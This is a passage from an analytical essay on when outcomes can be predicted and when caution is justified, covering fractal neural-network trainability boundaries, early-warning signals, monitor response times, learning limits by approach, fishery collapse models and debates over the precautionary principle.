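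The original result concerns starting points, but engineers mostly worry about settings. Joglekar, Ott and Yorke (2014) found that similar power laws commonly hold when a setting is uncertain and the question is whether the system's long-run behaviour is chaotic. They also found that two definitions of "uncertain" that look almost the same can give different exponents, so an exponent for one kind of error may not apply to another.

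### Fractal boundaries in training

Training a neural network repeats one update rule many times, which is also how mathematicians generate many well-known fractals. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, tested whether the boundary between stable and divergent training is also fractal. He repeatedly trained a tiny network, with 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units, from the same initial weights and on the same data. He varied only two hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training), the learning rates of the two layers. Each pixel in a 4,096 by 4,096 image represented one pair of learning rates, and its colour showed whether training converged or diverged. He zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

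New detail kept appearing across more than ten powers of ten in scale in all six of his set-ups. These included different activation functions, training on small random batches, training on a single example, and varying the initial weights instead of one of the learning rates. According to the summary in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025), the estimated dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, and the set-up with small batches had a dimension of 1.55.

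At a dimension of 1.98, halving the uncertain share would take about 50 doublings of precision, a factor of about $2^{50}$. Sohl-Dickstein's whole zoom sequence involved about as many doublings and ended at the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The factor is very rough, since a dimension of 1.97 would give $2^{33}$ and 1.99 would give $2^{100}$, but no practical improvement in measurement would achieve any of these.

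The error here comes from using one run to predict another, not from setting the learning rate, which engineers can do exactly. A trial run at a slightly different learning rate is little help in predicting the planned run if both are close to a fractal boundary. The planned run usually also differs in its data, size or hardware, and those differences can move the boundary.

Torkamandi extended the experiment to a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and trained it to predict the next character in Shakespeare. He varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for everything else. The boundary's dimension was between 1.54 and 1.98 in the three areas he examined.

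This is weaker evidence about divergence than it may look. The model had only 95,973 parameters. Torkamandi also counted a run as converged only if its loss was steady and had fallen below 40% of its starting value, so some runs he counted as failures may have learned poorly without diverging. Where final losses vary erratically, a sharp cut-off can produce a ragged boundary even if nothing diverges. An image with each pixel decided by a coin toss would also have a dimension close to 2. He fixed the initial weights and the data, so erratic outcomes would still mean that small changes in the learning rates matter a great deal, but they wouldn't show that the boundary between stable and divergent training is a fractal.

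Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, looked for the cause in a much simpler problem. He ran gradient descent on a single variable with the loss

$$x^2 + h\cos(2\pi x/\lambda)$$

which is a smooth bowl with ripples of height $h$ and wavelength $\lambda$. On steep ripples the gradient changes quickly with $x$. A slightly different learning rate therefore leads to a slightly different $x$, where the gradient may be very different, and the two runs separate. The boundary became fractal when $h/\lambda^2$ exceeded about $1/(2\pi^2)$, or 0.05. This is also the point at which the ripples make the loss non-convex, meaning that its curve bends downwards in places. Below that level the boundary was not fractal.

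Real losses are non-convex, so engineers can't use Liu's threshold to choose a safe setting. But the threshold does suggest that a smoother loss could make outcomes more predictable in cases where better measurement can't.

### How far the argument reaches

Training still has a predictable outcome when the starting point or setting is farther from the boundary than the error. Sohl-Dickstein found fractal structure only at the boundary, and Torkamandi found a region of stable convergence with a chaotic border around it. Someone who knows roughly where that border is can stay inside it without knowing its detailed shape.

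So sensitive dependence is a reason to keep a margin wide enough to cover the tangled part of the boundary and the error in locating it, but not to ban a whole region, such as all high learning rates. Even a margin may exclude the best hyperparameters, because they are typically near the edge of instability. A check can still be worth using if it only has to establish that a run is well on the safe side of the boundary, but probably not if it tries to pick out safe settings within the tangled part.

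The boundary may also be simpler in some places than in others. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which areas to magnify and says this biases the images. When the first layer's learning rate is very small, training is almost the same as linear regression, and that part of the boundary is not fractal.

No margin works for systems with a riddled basin, where every starting point that leads to one outcome has starting points arbitrarily close to it that lead to another. Neither training experiment showed anything like this across the whole plane.

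### Chance and early-warning signals

Random noise limits what a check can predict, however precise the check is. *Final state sensitivity in noisy chaotic scattering* (2021) shows that when noise acts on a chaotic system, some starting points have uncertain outcomes even with no measurement error. But people may still be able to measure whether noise can tip a system over more easily than before.

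If a bowl slowly becomes shallower, a ball inside it takes longer to roll back after each small knock. Researchers call this critical slowing down, which *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* describes as an increase in the time a system takes to recover from a disturbance as it approaches a tipping point. If a small displacement shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\theta t}$ and the knocks have a constant strength $\sigma$, the displacement has a variance of $\sigma^2/(2\theta)$ and its fluctuations typically last for a time of $1/\theta$. Both quadruple if $\theta$ falls from 1 to 0.25, and $\theta$ reaches zero at the tipping point. Someone who sees the fluctuations in a record become larger and slower can therefore suspect that a tipping point is near, even without a detailed model of the system.

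This works only if the bowl changes before the ball leaves it. An unusually strong series of knocks can also throw the ball out of an unchanged bowl, and then there is no slowing down to detect. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) argued that this happened in the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age. They analysed a high-resolution ice core, ruled out a gradual loss of stability, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered the events, which would make them very hard to predict.

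Later work supports a less clear-cut version of this. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials and the Younger Dryas-Preboreal* (2015) concludes that noise was partly responsible, and points out that noise plays some part in every tipping point of a randomly driven system. In a simulation in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2011), the system drifted towards its tipping point and away again under random noise. Most transitions happened when the system was closer to the tipping point. Some had a clear warning signal, but others had none. A monitor for such a system would catch some transitions in advance, but better instruments couldn't make it catch them all.

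### Selecting cases that ended in failure

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) identified a bias that can make warning signals look better than they are. They compare it to a California trial in which the prosecution argued that the defendant must be guilty because so few people would match the culprit's description. But if a description fits one person in a million, about five people in a city of five million will match it, so a match alone gives only about a one-in-five chance that the suspect is guilty. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

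Researchers can make the same mistake when they test a warning signal on historical collapses, because they chose those records for ending in collapse. A system can collapse by chance alone only after an unusually large excursion, and its variance rises during that excursion. The rise looks like an early-warning signal even though the system was no more fragile than before. The follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any large excursion can produce this misleading rise, whether or not a collapse follows. Records of excursions that ended harmlessly are much less likely to get into a collection of famous collapses.

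Records of collapses can show at most a signal's sensitivity, which is how often it appears before a collapse. Estimating its false-alarm rate requires records of cases where nothing went wrong. For the same reason, engineers who search failed training runs for rising gradient norms need to compare them with healthy runs.

That comparison can be discouraging even when researchers do it properly. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings found that common indicators could have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, although an indicator based on a model of the particular system did better. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (2019), Jäger and Füllsack identified classes of systems that always show early-warning signals but never have a critical transition.

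### When a monitor can't react in time

An alarm also has to come early enough. For failures that develop gradually, Nagaraj and Lee require that detection and reaction together take less time than the system takes to cross its safety limit. In one of their examples, a trading agent's leverage would drift to its limit in 20 seconds. If a monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the response comes after about 3.5 seconds, which is soon enough. With 30 seconds between readings, the agent can cross the limit before the next one.

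They then consider an event that is instantaneous and irreversible, such as a payment that no one can recall. They assume that it has a constant hazard $\Lambda$, meaning a constant chance of happening per unit of time, and that nothing the monitor does affects this hazard. The probability that the event happens within a time $T$ is then

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$$

whatever the number of monitors, their alarm levels or how often they look. With an invented hazard of 0.1% per day, the probability over 100 days is 9.5%. According to Nagaraj and Lee, only prevention can lower it, for example by taking away the agent's ability to make payments.

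The mathematics is correct, but the result follows almost directly from the assumption that monitoring can't affect the hazard. If it can't, then it also can't affect a probability that depends only on the hazard and the time. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this by presenting the result as a consequence of the assumption. Their simulations can't test the assumption, because they draw the time of the event independently of the monitor.

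Nagaraj and Lee defend the assumption by arguing that a controller can detect an instantaneous event only when it happens, which is too late to stop it. Their argument holds for a monitor that watches for the event itself. But a monitor that watches for a warning sign can work without predicting when the event will happen, as long as it can detect that the hazard has risen and can stop the activity.

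Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each day a warning sign is present and a negligible chance otherwise, and the sign would last 30 days. Without intervention, the probability of the event is 26%. If a monitor detects the sign and stops the activity after two days, the probability falls to 2%, even though the event is still instantaneous and irreversible. Preventing the sign from arising would remove that 2% as well, which could justify a blanket rule if the loss were large enough. The limit applies in full only when the hazard doesn't vary with anything the monitor can detect, or when nobody can stop the activity in time.

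Checks can also fail because the event is instantaneous. Banks and exchanges can give a monitor time to intervene by adding a settlement delay or a confirmation step between an instruction and its final effect. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention, so their claim that only prevention works is partly a matter of definition. Checking each case becomes possible again if the delay lasts longer than the check and the response together.

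Most training failures are not irreversible in this sense. If engineers have kept a checkpoint from before the trouble began, a late alarm wastes some computing but doesn't ruin the run.

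## When checking means going closer

Some limits can be found only by moving towards them, so checking requires the approach that a blanket rule would forbid. If crossing the limit is irreversible, a check that finds it has already caused the failure.

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) studies a commercial version of this problem. A company gains by sending a customer more emails, but if it sends too many, she unsubscribes for good. The limit differs between customers, and the company can find it only by sending more.

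### A limit somewhere between 0 and 1

Suppose the safe limit never moves and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In each period a person chooses a level $x$ and receives a payoff of $x$, unless $x$ is above the limit, in which case she receives nothing in that period or any later one. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, so receiving 1 in every period is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$.

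If she moves once to level $x$ and stays there, she is safe with probability $1-x$. Her expected value is

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{1-\gamma}$$

which is highest at $x = 1/2$, whatever the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 2.5.

This policy is bold, since it fails immediately half the time. It makes sense only because the sole loss from a crossing is future payoffs, and staying low gives up some of those too. Patience increases both losses in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the choice.

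If a crossing also causes some further loss $K$, the best level becomes $(1-(1-\gamma)K)/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a further loss of 5 lowers the best level to one quarter, and a further loss of 10 lowers it to zero. The activity would be worth 10 if the limit were 1 and she knew it, so in this example a complete ban is best when a crossing would destroy at least as much outside the activity as the activity could ever produce.

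### Why small steps gain nothing

Going straight to one half gives her an expected payoff of one quarter in every period. No other plan does better, including the seemingly safer one of creeping upwards and stopping at the first sign of trouble. In any period, she receives her chosen level $x$ only if the limit is at least as high as every level she has tried, including this one. The probability of that is at most $1-x$, so her expected payoff for the period is at most $x(1-x)$, which never exceeds one quarter.

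For example, she could spend one period at one quarter before moving to one half. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this lowers her expected value from 2.5 to 2.4375. She still fails half the time, but the failure sometimes comes a period later.

The small step is worthless because she can't use the result. If she survives at one quarter, she goes on to one half as planned. If she doesn't, she has no decisions left to make. Surviving at one half may tempt her to go higher, and a cap set in advance would prevent this. A move to 0.6 would succeed four times in five, giving an average of 0.48 per period instead of the 0.5 guaranteed by staying at one half.

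Johari and Schmit prove the result for any reward $r(x)$ and any distribution of limits, as long as the limit stays fixed over time. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the limit is below $x$, the best policy is to go straight to the level that maximises $r(x)(1-F(x))$ and stay there, provided that only one level does so. If chance sets a new limit every period, surviving yesterday is no evidence of safety today, and the best level depends heavily on patience. In the uniform example, it is 0.24 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.09 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Small movements in the limit matter less. If the limit moves by up to 0.01 around a fixed value and $\gamma = 0.9$, some constant level comes within 0.2 of the best possible expected value.

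If she could learn the limit without approaching it, she would choose exactly that level and receive one half per period on average, doubling her expected value from 2.5 to 5. A simulation, a small-scale copy or someone else's experience could therefore be worth as much as the activity itself.

A company with many customers can learn about the limits of the others from the customers it loses. In a simulation by Johari and Schmit, a strategy that first found the limits of 110 users and then fixed one level for everyone else lost less than two standard learning algorithms did. The strategy had an advantage, because Johari and Schmit gave it the reward for each level in advance.

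### When a crossing can be survived

Small steps become useful if a crossing sometimes gives only a warning. Suppose that after a crossing, with probability $q$, she loses only the current period's payoff, learns that she has crossed, and can retreat. Let $a$ be the highest level she knows to be safe and $b$ the lowest she knows to be unsafe, or 1 if she has had no warning.

Moving up by a small amount $\varepsilon$ gains her $\varepsilon$ in every period, worth $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, if she doesn't cross. The chance of crossing is $\varepsilon/(b-a)$. A crossing loses her the whole value of staying at $a$, except that with probability $q$ she can return there one period later, so the average loss is $a(1-\gamma q)/(1-\gamma)$. The step is therefore worth taking as long as

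$$b - a > a(1-\gamma q)$$

If every crossing is fatal, $q = 0$ and she should stop at one half, as before. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no warnings so far, she should keep testing higher levels up to about 0.65 if half of all crossings are survivable, and up to about 0.91 if all of them are. She never finds the exact limit even when crossing can't end the game, because eventually a more precise answer is worth less than the payoff she would risk. Johari and Schmit call this partial learning and prove that it holds for a broad class of distributions.

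They also calculated the best first step. It is above one half when most crossings are survivable, because she can try for a high limit and retreat if she is wrong. It is below one half when most crossings are fatal and the future matters a lot. A slight chance of a warning can make people more careful at the start, because it gives them a reason to approach gradually.

Checkpoints raise $q$ in a training run. A warning that appears before the limit would help similarly, if it were reliable.

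### Limits that bad luck can cross

In the uniform example, a person who stays at a safe level is safe forever, but many real quantities move on their own. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies a manager who draws on reserves that also rise and fall at random. The system tips irreversibly if the reserves fall to an unknown level. The manager learns more about that level only when the reserves reach a new minimum, which is also the only time the system can tip.

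The manager usually does best to let the reserves grow to a buffer and extract only the excess. Because the tipping point may be lower than the past minimum, the buffer is smaller than it would be if the tipping point were known to be exactly at that minimum.

In some cases the manager would like to extract a large amount at once but might overshoot the tipping point. No policy is then exactly optimal, but the manager can get as close to the ideal as they like by extracting continuously and fast enough. Gradual movement helps here, unlike in the uniform example, because the resource is poorer after tipping but still has value, and a manager who stops as soon as it tips has more of it left.

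Other models replace the fixed limit with a hazard, a chance of tipping per unit of time, which may rise as the resource shrinks. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) points out that a resource with a constant positive hazard eventually tips even if its manager keeps the stock steady. Caution can then only delay the failure, and it isn't obvious that a manager should be more careful.

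Reed and Echavarría Heras, in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, summarise Reed's 1988 analysis of a fishery that may suddenly collapse. Let $S$ be the fish stock, $G(S)$ its natural growth, $h(S)$ the hazard and $r$ the discount rate. If the cost of catching a fish doesn't depend on the stock, the best stock satisfies

$$G'(S) = r + h(S) + \frac{h'(S)\,G(S)}{r + h(S)}$$

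The left side is the extra growth from leaving one more fish in the sea, and the right side is the return needed to make leaving it worthwhile. The hazard raises the required return because a fish left in the sea may not be there later. But if a larger stock lowers the hazard, $h'(S)$ is negative and the last term reduces the required return.

Either effect can be larger. Take $G(S) = 0.5S(1-S)$ and a discount rate of 5%. Without any risk of collapse, the best stock is 0.45. A constant hazard of 5% lowers it to 0.40. If the hazard is instead $0.1(1-S)$, the best stock is about 0.53, even though the hazard at that stock is 4.7%. The manager should conserve more than in a risk-free fishery only in the last case, where conservation reduces the risk. Reed and Echavarría Heras also show that, when a larger stock lowers the hazard, a penalty for collapse beyond the lost fish raises the best stock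 further. With a constant hazard, the penalty makes no difference, because the manager can't affect the risk.

*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) compares a collapse with a change that slows the stock's growth but leaves the existing stock intact. The results below are relative to management without either risk.

| | Hazard unaffected by the stock | Hazard falls as the stock grows |
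| --- | --- | --- |
| The stock collapses | More exploitation | Either more or less |
| The stock survives but grows more slowly | No change | More caution |

If the stock survives, nobody gains by harvesting it before it disappears, so only the reason for protecting it remains. De Zeeuw and Zemel likewise find in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* that a possible jump in the damage from pollution favours caution.

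These results assume that each extra unit of harvest is worth the same. Later work described by To drops this assumption and finds that more aggressive harvesting can be best even when the stock would survive, if the planner doesn't much mind large swings in the harvest. Caution is also useful only if it makes crossing the threshold less likely. Polasky and colleagues describe a study by Brozovic and Schlenker in which greater randomness at first increased the best amount of caution, but then reduced it because very large shocks would push the system across the threshold almost regardless of what the manager did.

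### Waiting for information from elsewhere

A person can sometimes wait while others find out how dangerous the approach is. Suppose that draining a wetland would earn its owner 3 this year. From next year, the drained land is equally likely to be worth 10 or, because of flooding, minus 10. Nobody can restore the wetland afterwards. Ignoring discounting, draining it now has an expected value of 3. If the owner will learn nothing more, waiting is worth nothing on average, so he should drain it now.

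Now suppose a study will show next year which outcome is true. If the owner waits, he can choose to drain the wetland only if the news is good. Waiting is worth 5 on average, while draining now is still worth 3 because the study would come too late to affect his decision, so he should wait.

This is the irreversibility effect, which Arrow and Fisher and, separately, Henry described in 1974. Expecting to learn more should lead a risk-neutral society to avoid decisions it can't undo. The quasi-option value, 5 for the wetland, is the extra value of keeping a choice open because information is coming. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) generalises the idea. A person who expects information maximises the same quantity as one who doesn't, plus the value the information will have after the first decision. Here that value is 5 after waiting and zero after draining.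 Whenever a bolder first decision makes later information less valuable, expected learning favours a more cautious start.

The argument depends on the study going ahead while the wetland is intact. In the uniform example, the person learns nothing while staying at a low level, so waiting has no quasi-option value. The irreversibility effect can justify a temporary ban while research continues by other means, but it gives no reason to wait for information that only an approach can provide.

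### When expected learning favours less caution

Prevention can be irreversible too. A factory owner who installs pollution controls and then learns that the pollution was harmless can't get the money back. So expecting to learn more about the harm can be a reason to delay the controls.

Even without such costs, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the prospect of better science has two opposing effects. In their model, people consume a good that may be toxic. Part of today's consumption remains in the environment tomorrow, and scientists may learn how harmful the good is before people choose tomorrow's consumption. Better information will let people adapt, which makes them richer on average and less worried about using the good now. But their future consumption will also depend more on what scientists learn, and this added risk is a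 reason to consume less now.

Which effect is larger depends on the utility function $v$, which measures how much people value consumption. Risk aversion is $A = -v''/v'$, and prudence, which measures how strongly people save against future risk, is $P = -v'''/v''$. Expecting to learn more lowers the best level of consumption now if $P > 2A$ and raises it if $P < 2A$. This holds if the risk is small, if the damage has only two possible sizes, or if $1/A$ is a linear function of consumption. Gollier and colleagues show that for any utility function outside that linear family, expecting to learn more justifies more caution under some risks and less under others.

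For the common utility function $v(c) = c^{1-g}/(1-g)$, risk aversion is $g/c$ and prudence is $(g+1)/c$, so the condition is $g < 1$. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of $g$ from 0.1 to 100, a range too wide to show whether the condition holds. Some explanations of stock-market returns require $g$ to be about 30, in which case learning would favour less caution.

They also worked through an example using a closely related utility function. News could shift the odds of high or low damage from even to as much as 70 to 30. At $g = 0.5$, expecting the most informative news cut today's consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if nobody could remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. At $g = 2$, more informative news raised today's consumption when people could remove the stock. When they couldn't, the effect depended on how informative the news was.

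These conditions concern only the effect of expecting to know more later. A danger can still justify caution now on the existing evidence.

### Avoidance stops the learning

The loss from avoidance, $B$ in the earlier formulas, includes what each avoided case would have yielded but not the lost chance to discover that the rule is wrong.

In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between crossing long grass and making a detour. If she crosses, a snake may bite her, painfully but not fatally. The probability of a bite is fixed, but she doesn't know what it is. She finds out whether a snake was there only if she crosses.

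If she knows the odds, she should cross when the probability of a bite is below the break-even level $B/L$. When she has to estimate them, it can make sense to cross even if her estimate is somewhat above that level, because what she learns can improve later choices. Her best strategy is to compare the sure payoff of the detour with the Gittins index of crossing, a number that includes the benefit of learning.

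De Lara shows that someone who follows this strategy switches at most once. If she is crossing, only a bite can make her stop, since a safe crossing makes the next one look better. Once she takes the detour, her evidence never changes, so she keeps taking it.

Suppose the break-even probability is 10% and the true probability is 5%. So far she has had 1 bite in 12 crossings, and a snake bites her on the next one. Her estimate rises to 2 in 13, or about 15%. If she stops crossing, she will keep believing the risk is three times its true size. Another 100 crossings with 5 bites would lower her estimate to about 6% and show her that the detour wasn't worthwhile.

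This error is always an overestimate of the danger. People stop crossing only when their estimate is at or above the break-even level, so if the true danger is below that level, everyone who stops has overestimated it. But someone who wrongly keeps crossing dangerous grass keeps getting bitten and can correct the mistake.

Her strategy was still the best one given what she knew. The same is true in the uniform example. A person who has survived at one half faces a limit that averages three quarters, so she gives up an average of a quarter per period, half of what she receives. She is still right not to try for more.

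De Lara suggests that the countries that gave up nuclear power after the 2011 accident in Japan may have ended their experiment in this way. The comparison is loose, because those countries can still learn from reactors elsewhere. Learning from elsewhere is also the main remedy for the problem. A group that forbids an approach can still collect evidence from other groups, from small-scale copies, or from a few deliberate tests where it could survive a failure.

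Evidence from going closer matters more when the danger can change. In De Lara's model, the probability of a bite is constant, so a correct decision to avoid the grass stays correct. But if the snakes later leave, people who always take the detour will not notice.

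## Repeated exposure and the precautionary principle

A person who keeps crossing the long grass learns from each snake bite because she survives it. If a single bite could kill her, she would also have to consider how the risk adds up over all her planned crossings.

### How small risks add up

Risk accumulates over separate approaches much as a constant hazard does over time. If each approach has an independent probability $p$ of failure, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ approaches is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.001, this probability is 9.5% after 100 approaches and 63% after 1,000. A check that catches nine failures in ten cuts $p$ to 0.0001, which lets people make ten times as many approaches for the same total risk. The probability of at least one failure is then about 9.5% after 1,000 approaches, but it still reaches 63% after 10,000.

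That alone doesn't justify avoidance if people can recover from a failure. Suppose avoiding a case takes one day and a failure loses 100 days. Over 1,000 cases, people lose 100 days on average by going ahead and 1,000 days by avoiding every case. Going ahead is better, even though at least one failure is likely. Both losses grow in proportion to the number of cases, so that number doesn't change which choice is better.

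The number of cases matters when one failure ends the series, because the failure also destroys every later payoff. In this invented example, a person receives 1 in each period if she avoids the sign and 1.2 if she approaches it, but a failure leaves her with nothing from then on. The check is free, catches nine failures in ten and never raises a false alarm. The table shows her expected total, without discounting.

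| Periods | Always approach | Check each time | Always avoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 114 | 119 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 758 | 1,142 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,199 | 7,584 | 10,000 |

Over 100 periods, the extra 20% is worth the risk even without a check. Over 1,000 periods, it is worth the risk only with a check, and over 10,000 she should always avoid the sign. Discounting has much the same effect as shortening the series. With a discount factor of 0.99, always approaching is worth 109 and always avoiding is worth 100. With a factor of 0.999, approaching is worth 600 and avoiding is worth 1,000.

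The formula assumes that each approach carries a fresh risk, which isn't always true. When a limit is fixed, someone who has survived at a given level can return to it safely. People may also not know the risk. If it is equally likely to be zero or 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but the probability of a failure within 1,000 approaches is 43% instead of 63%, and it never exceeds 50%. The risk may also fall as people learn. If it starts at 0.001 and drops by 1% with each approach, the total probability of failure stays below 10%, however many approaches people make.

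### What a precautionary rule contains

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before there is conclusive evidence of harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the motivation for it is that regulators often disregarded possible harms until scientists had proved the causal link. With asbestos and lung disease, that proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

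In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel divides any version of the principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. The harm condition describes the threat that triggers the rule, and the knowledge condition describes how much people must know about the threat.

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted in 1992, is a weak version of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, cites two examples of strong versions: the United Nations' World Charter for Nature and the Wingspread Statement, which came out of a meeting of environmentalists.

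| | Threat | Knowledge | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Rio Declaration*, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | No full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Potential adverse effects | No full understanding of the effects | Don't proceed |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | No scientific proof of some causal links | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed |

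Principle 15 rules out only one excuse for delay, and only for cost-effective measures against serious threats. A regulator could comply by checking each case. The two strong versions don't require measures to be cost-effective or threats to be serious or irreversible. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* finds that a formulation by the risk researcher Terje Aven similarly requires caution whenever its conditions hold, whether or not caution is cost-effective.

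A shifted burden of proof still allows people to check, but it makes avoidance the default. How strict this is depends on what regulators accept as proof. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001 per approach, a developer would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure. If the risk were exactly 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in those 3,000 would be 95%. When a failure is irreversible, nobody can responsibly collect such evidence by approaching. The shifted burden then amounts to a prohibition unless the evidence can come from elsewhere, such as tests on small-scale copies or a good understanding of how the failure happens.

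### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict version of the principle, but only for a narrow class of dangers. They hold that people shouldn't take an action that might cause severe harm to health or the environment worldwide unless it is almost certainly safe. For other actions, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

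They first distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads through a connected system. Spreading harm can end in ruin, which they model as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune can't return to the table, and an extinct species can't recover. After a local loss, people outside the damaged area can help with repairs. By this standard, most of the failures discussed so far are not ruin. The loss of a shuttle is irreversible for its crew but doesn't spread, and engineers can restart a diverged training run from a checkpoint.

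The next premise is that small risks of ruin accumulate. Someone who takes a "one-off" risk and survives has the same reason to take another, and the probability of ruin approaches 1 as the exposures continue. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This is too strong, because ten exposures to a risk of 1 in 10,000 add up to only about 0.1%, and a risk that shrinks fast enough with each exposure never adds up to certainty. The premise does support judging the whole series of exposures that a policy would permit, instead of each one separately.

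They then argue that the harm is infinite. They measure harm by the destruction over all the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite gain can compensate for it.

The remaining premise concerns evidence. Ruin can't show up in past data, because the first instance is also the last, and experiments can't reproduce everything that might happen in a complex system. But Taleb and colleagues think that analysts can often tell whether a harm could spread by studying how the parts of the system connect, without estimating the harm's probability. They add that doubt about the science calls for more caution. If someone's distrust of climate models widens the range of outcomes he considers possible without moving its centre, he will consider extreme warming more likely.

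They would apply the precautionary principle to only one of their two test cases. They would weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power as long as it stays on a small scale, because scientists have studied its dangers extensively and the harm from an accident would be far from global. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops because the plants can cross-breed with wild ones and nobody could then separate them, and because foods made from the crops reach so many people.

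The verdict on engineered crops is weaker than the general argument, because a gene's ability to spread everywhere doesn't show that it could cause destruction everywhere. Taleb and colleagues reply in part that traditional breeding changes crops slowly and locally, so harmful variants die out before they spread, while engineered varieties skip this process. That is a reason to expect more mistakes from engineering, but a mistake would still need some way to cause ruin.

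### Small probabilities of ruin are everywhere

If ruin counts as infinite harm, any probability of it above zero is enough to forbid an action. But almost any action could conceivably lead to catastrophe, and so could refusing to act. A vaccine programme or a new crop might conceivably cause a disaster or prevent one. When every option has infinite expected harm, the calculation can't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of ruin from an even chance.

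Taleb and colleagues answer that people can treat some risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. This evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would be here to examine the record if the Earth hadn't survived. The answer also conflicts with the premise of infinite harm. They describe a rise in the probability of ruin from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-30}$ as not very worrying, but infinite harm multiplied by $10^{-30}$ is still infinite. They need a cut-off below which they ignore a probability, and applying it requires at least a rough estimate of the probability.

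Treating ruin as a very large but finite loss avoids the problem. Something that faces an unrelated 1 in 10,000 risk of destruction each year will last about 10,000 years on average, so destroying it now loses about 10,000 years of its existence. Giving up one year's worth of benefits would then be justified if it removed a risk of ruin above 1 in 10,000. The argument keeps most of its practical force, because avoidance is still better than all but the most sensitive checks when the loss $L$ is large. A finite loss also lets people compare two options that both carry some risk of ruin.

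### Rules that forbid every option

Sunstein's objection applies even when nobody claims that the harm is infinite. He takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment with some minimal scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation can create such risks too. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, substitutes for asbestos have their own dangers, and long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both action and inaction, so *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues for rejecting it because "it leads in no direction at all".

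Sunstein's discussion of arsenic in American drinking water has the most detailed numbers. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have led to over 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost more than \$200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending on regulation may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Estimates of how much spending leads to one extra death ranged from \$7 million to \$50 million, so \$200 million might cause up to about 30 deaths. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and both the effect and its mechanism are in dispute. He only needs the effect to be possible, because the strong principle treats a possible harm as enough.

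The objection is sound against a principle that covers every possible harm. It is weaker against a blanket rule that only takes money or time to follow, because the rule's own effects don't trigger it unless someone counts the health effects of spending, as in the arsenic case. Sunstein also grants that the principle might help correct officials' neglect of distant risks, though this is a claim about how people decide, not about which option is best.

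### Restricting the trigger

One way to avoid paralysis is to require that the threat be credible. Hopster writes that scholars of the principle, despite their other disagreements, seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. This requirement rules out most imagined catastrophes. But as Steel points out, a minimum standard of evidence can't prevent paralysis when the side effects of the precaution meet the same standard. More warming from extra coal plants, for example, is a realistic possibility.

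Another reply limits which harms count in a given context. The philosopher Per Sandin argues, for example, that giving antibiotics to a surgical patient is a precaution against infection and should be judged only as that. Steel objects that nobody deciding on the best practice has a good reason to ignore antibiotic resistance. Steel also rejects the idea that the principle rests on a special duty not to cause harm, since a government may itself cause harm by imposing a regulation.

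Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, restricts the rule much further. He starts from maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to Steel, Gardiner would apply it only under four conditions: people know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Under these conditions the rule can't paralyse anyone, because the precaution has no serious downside.

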